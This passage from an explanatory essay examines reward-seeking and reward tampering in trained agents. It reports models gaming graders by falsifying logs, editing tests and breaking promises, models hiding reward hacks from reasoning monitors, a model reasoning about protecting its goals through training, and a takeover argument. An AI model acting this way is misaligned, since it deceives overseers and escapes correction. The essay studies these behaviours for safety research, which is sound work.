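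There are real examples of both. KataGo searches for moves that it expects to win, yet it lost over 97% of its games to an adversary that amateurs can beat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The agent learned to run to the right through the level, which earned the reward in training even though the agent wasn't pursuing the coin.

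So we can't tell whether an agent pursues reward just from how high or low its score is. A better test is to change what the agent believes about the reward and see whether its behavior changes.

### A chance to tamper once in a million episodes

Even a guarantee that an agent is near-optimal may not settle whether it tampers. Suppose each episode has 200 steps, and the ordinary task is worth up to 100. In one episode out of a million, the agent also gets a chance to tamper, which adds another 100. An agent that ignores every such chance loses

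100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 per episode.

The table shows four policies and how far each falls short of the optimum.

| Performance on the task | Response to a chance to tamper | Average shortfall per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always tampers | 0 |
| Perfect | Never tampers | 0.0001 |
| Loses 0.9 | Always tampers | 0.9 |
| Loses 0.9 | Never tampers | 0.9001 |

All four are ε-optimal for ε = 1, so a guarantee at that accuracy permits both tampering and not tampering. The agent that does the task perfectly and never tampers is also much closer to optimal than the one that does the task slightly worse and always tampers. The guarantee would need an ε below 0.0001 to exclude agents that never tamper. Because the lower bound for the tree grows as 1/ε², reducing ε from 1 to 0.0001 multiplies the bound by 100 million.

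More generally, suppose a chance to tamper arises with probability p per episode and tampering adds G to the return. An agent that takes a fraction f of its chances falls short by at least (1−f)pG, so an ε-optimal agent must satisfy

f ≥ 1 − ε/(pG).

With ε = 1, G = 100 and p = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is negative, so the condition excludes nothing. If the opportunity instead arises in one episode out of ten, pG is 10 and the agent must take at least 90% of its opportunities.

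This gives a better version of the first argument, one that assumes the agent is near-optimal rather than optimal. It works if, in the environment where the agent is near-optimal, opportunities to tamper are common and tampering earns more reward. But developers are then more likely to notice the tampering during training and change the environment. They are much less likely to see tampering if opportunities for it are rare. If an opportunity arises about once in a million episodes, a training run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a billion episodes after release would contain about 1,000.

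The PAC-MDP count for an unbroken stream of experience is stricter in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state. Ignoring a large reward within reach therefore counts as a mistake, however rarely the chance comes up. But with a million states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the guarantee allows R-MAX about 10²⁵ mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. An agent could meet this guarantee and still ignore every chance to tamper that it encountered.

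### Does the case for tampering need optimality?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to tamper. The argument doesn't start from convergence. It can be set out as follows:

1. The agent learns from data what its goal is, and makes plans to achieve that goal in an environment it doesn't fully know.
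2. It considers more than one explanation of its rewards. Perhaps a reward means that something about the world is satisfactory, or perhaps the goal is simply the sending of the reward.
3. No observation can refute the second explanation.
4. The agent isn't so strongly biased towards the first explanation that it ignores the second.
5. It can find some way to intervene in how the reward is sent, and doing so is worth the cost.

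The agent then has an incentive to intervene.

For example, suppose an inspector looks over a factory and types a score between 0 and 1 into a computer, which passes the score to the agent as its reward. If the agent receives 0.8, this may be because the inspector was fairly satisfied or because the computer sent the number 0.8. The agent can't tell which explanation is right from ordinary work, because the computer always sends the score the inspector typed. It could test them by changing the number on the computer. If it changes 0.8 to 1 and receives a reward of 1, the result fits only the second explanation.

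Suppose the agent gives the second explanation a probability of just 10%. Honest work earns 0.8 per step, control of the computer would earn 1, and 1,000 steps remain. Testing the idea uses up one step and so costs at most 0.8. The expected gain is

0.1 × 0.2 × 999 ≈ 20.

A competent planner would therefore run the test. The planner doesn't have to be optimal, or even very accurate. If it underestimates the probability by a factor of ten, it still calculates an expected gain of about 2, which is more than it would lose by running the test. An agent could make this decision correctly and still run the rest of the factory badly.

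Lower bounds on finding near-optimal policies don't refute the argument. They could still matter to premise 5, because the agent has to learn how it receives its reward. A tabular learner can't know that tampering increases its reward until it has tried it. But an agent that can read the computer's manual, or that learned about computers from text, may infer this without trying it.

Turner's essay conflicts with the first premise. Cohen and colleagues analyze an agent that forms beliefs about its goal and plans accordingly. Turner argues that policy-gradient training tends to produce an agent whose decisions depend on whatever it was thinking about when it earned reward, such as trash. Both could be right about the agents they describe. They disagree about which description fits the agents people will build, and the amount of data needed for optimality doesn't settle that.

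Cohen and colleagues also discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their concerns about each. One is myopia, in which the agent considers only the near future. With three steps left instead of 1,000, the test in the factory has an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04, which is too small for the agent to run it. Another is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might take. If a person would tamper once in a million decisions, this agent would do so at most once in 10,000. The others are imitating people, avoiding risk and inferring a goal from people's behavior.

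A University of Oxford summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the more dramatic conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. This requires much more than competent planning, because the agent would also have to overcome people's efforts to stop it. In the summary, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions.

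### Reasoning about graders in language models

Recent language models provide evidence about agents that are clearly not optimal. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, is the best-studied case, though newer models have far surpassed it.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of an early part of o3's reinforcement learning, which aimed only to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, beyond what the task mentions. Metagaming became more common during this training, in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

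In a task that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning didn't explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grader in the files it could access. However, successful reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, remained very rare in training.

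What a model writes about its grader may not affect what it does, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured whether a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader. They define reward-seeking as this kind of sensitivity and, citing Turner, distinguish it from merely taking actions that earn high reward.

For each experiment, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a certain behavior and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, not how an AI model had responded to them, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

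The researchers included the second party because the results of early trials were ambiguous. A model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style of code might conclude that users liked it too, so it could be switching to that style to please the users. Putting the parties in conflict removes this ambiguity.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then it can't finish its programming task without it. The table shows how often two versions of o3, saved early and late in the same capabilities training, broke the promise.

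| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's odds of breaking its promise by a factor of about 2, and the late version's by a factor of about 70. The late version's large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. When it believed the grader wanted the task finished, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

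The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while behavior in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear in short programming tasks and in the test with the promise, but weaker and less consistent in longer programming exercises.

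They checked the method on models they had trained to please one particular party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still sided with the grader slightly more often in three of the four sets of tasks. They then tried it on two Redwood Research models that had learned during reinforcement learning to edit the tests that graded their code. Over that training, the average shift in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

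This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes a grader wants, long before the model is optimal. But the o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The test also doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

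Højmark and colleagues describe related findings in newer models. In about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so thinking about the grader was helping that model score well.

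### Shortcuts that a model doesn't mention

If models can exploit their grading without mentioning it, studies that rely on written reasoning will miss some cases. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

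- Features of the answers associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training.
- Words associated with hacking became 61% less common.
- The proportion of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the decrease. If the total number of hacks grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

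These results are consistent with both Turner's account and the idea that the model was seeking reward. Training made high-scoring answers more likely, and the pressure on the reasoning made mentions of hacking rarer. A model could learn to hack silently in this way without considering what its grader would reward. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

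### Reasoning about the effects of training

An agent that understands its training may also act to protect goals other than reward. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports an example from GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. In transcripts of standard tests, the model occasionally considered how its answers might change future models. For instance, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Nothing in these tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to provoke such thoughts.

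This is close to the reasoning of Turner's imagined trash-collecting robot, which leaves the button alone because pressing it would change its goals. In the GLM-5.3 examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them, by behaving well in training and differently afterwards.

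Their best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, a model might first learn to think about its grader because doing so earns reward, and later use that understanding for another purpose. The evidence is still thin, because the finding comes from reading transcripts and the reported frequency, "occasionally", is not a measured rate.

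### Less cheating in newer models

Models can become more sensitive to graders without cheating more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Their developers may have trained them to care more about doing the task as intended. But a model that pursues reward would also stop cheating if it expected the grader to detect and penalize cheating, just as the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

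OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about o3. Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming in the log-falsification task fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In another task, where a high score would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and bad actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
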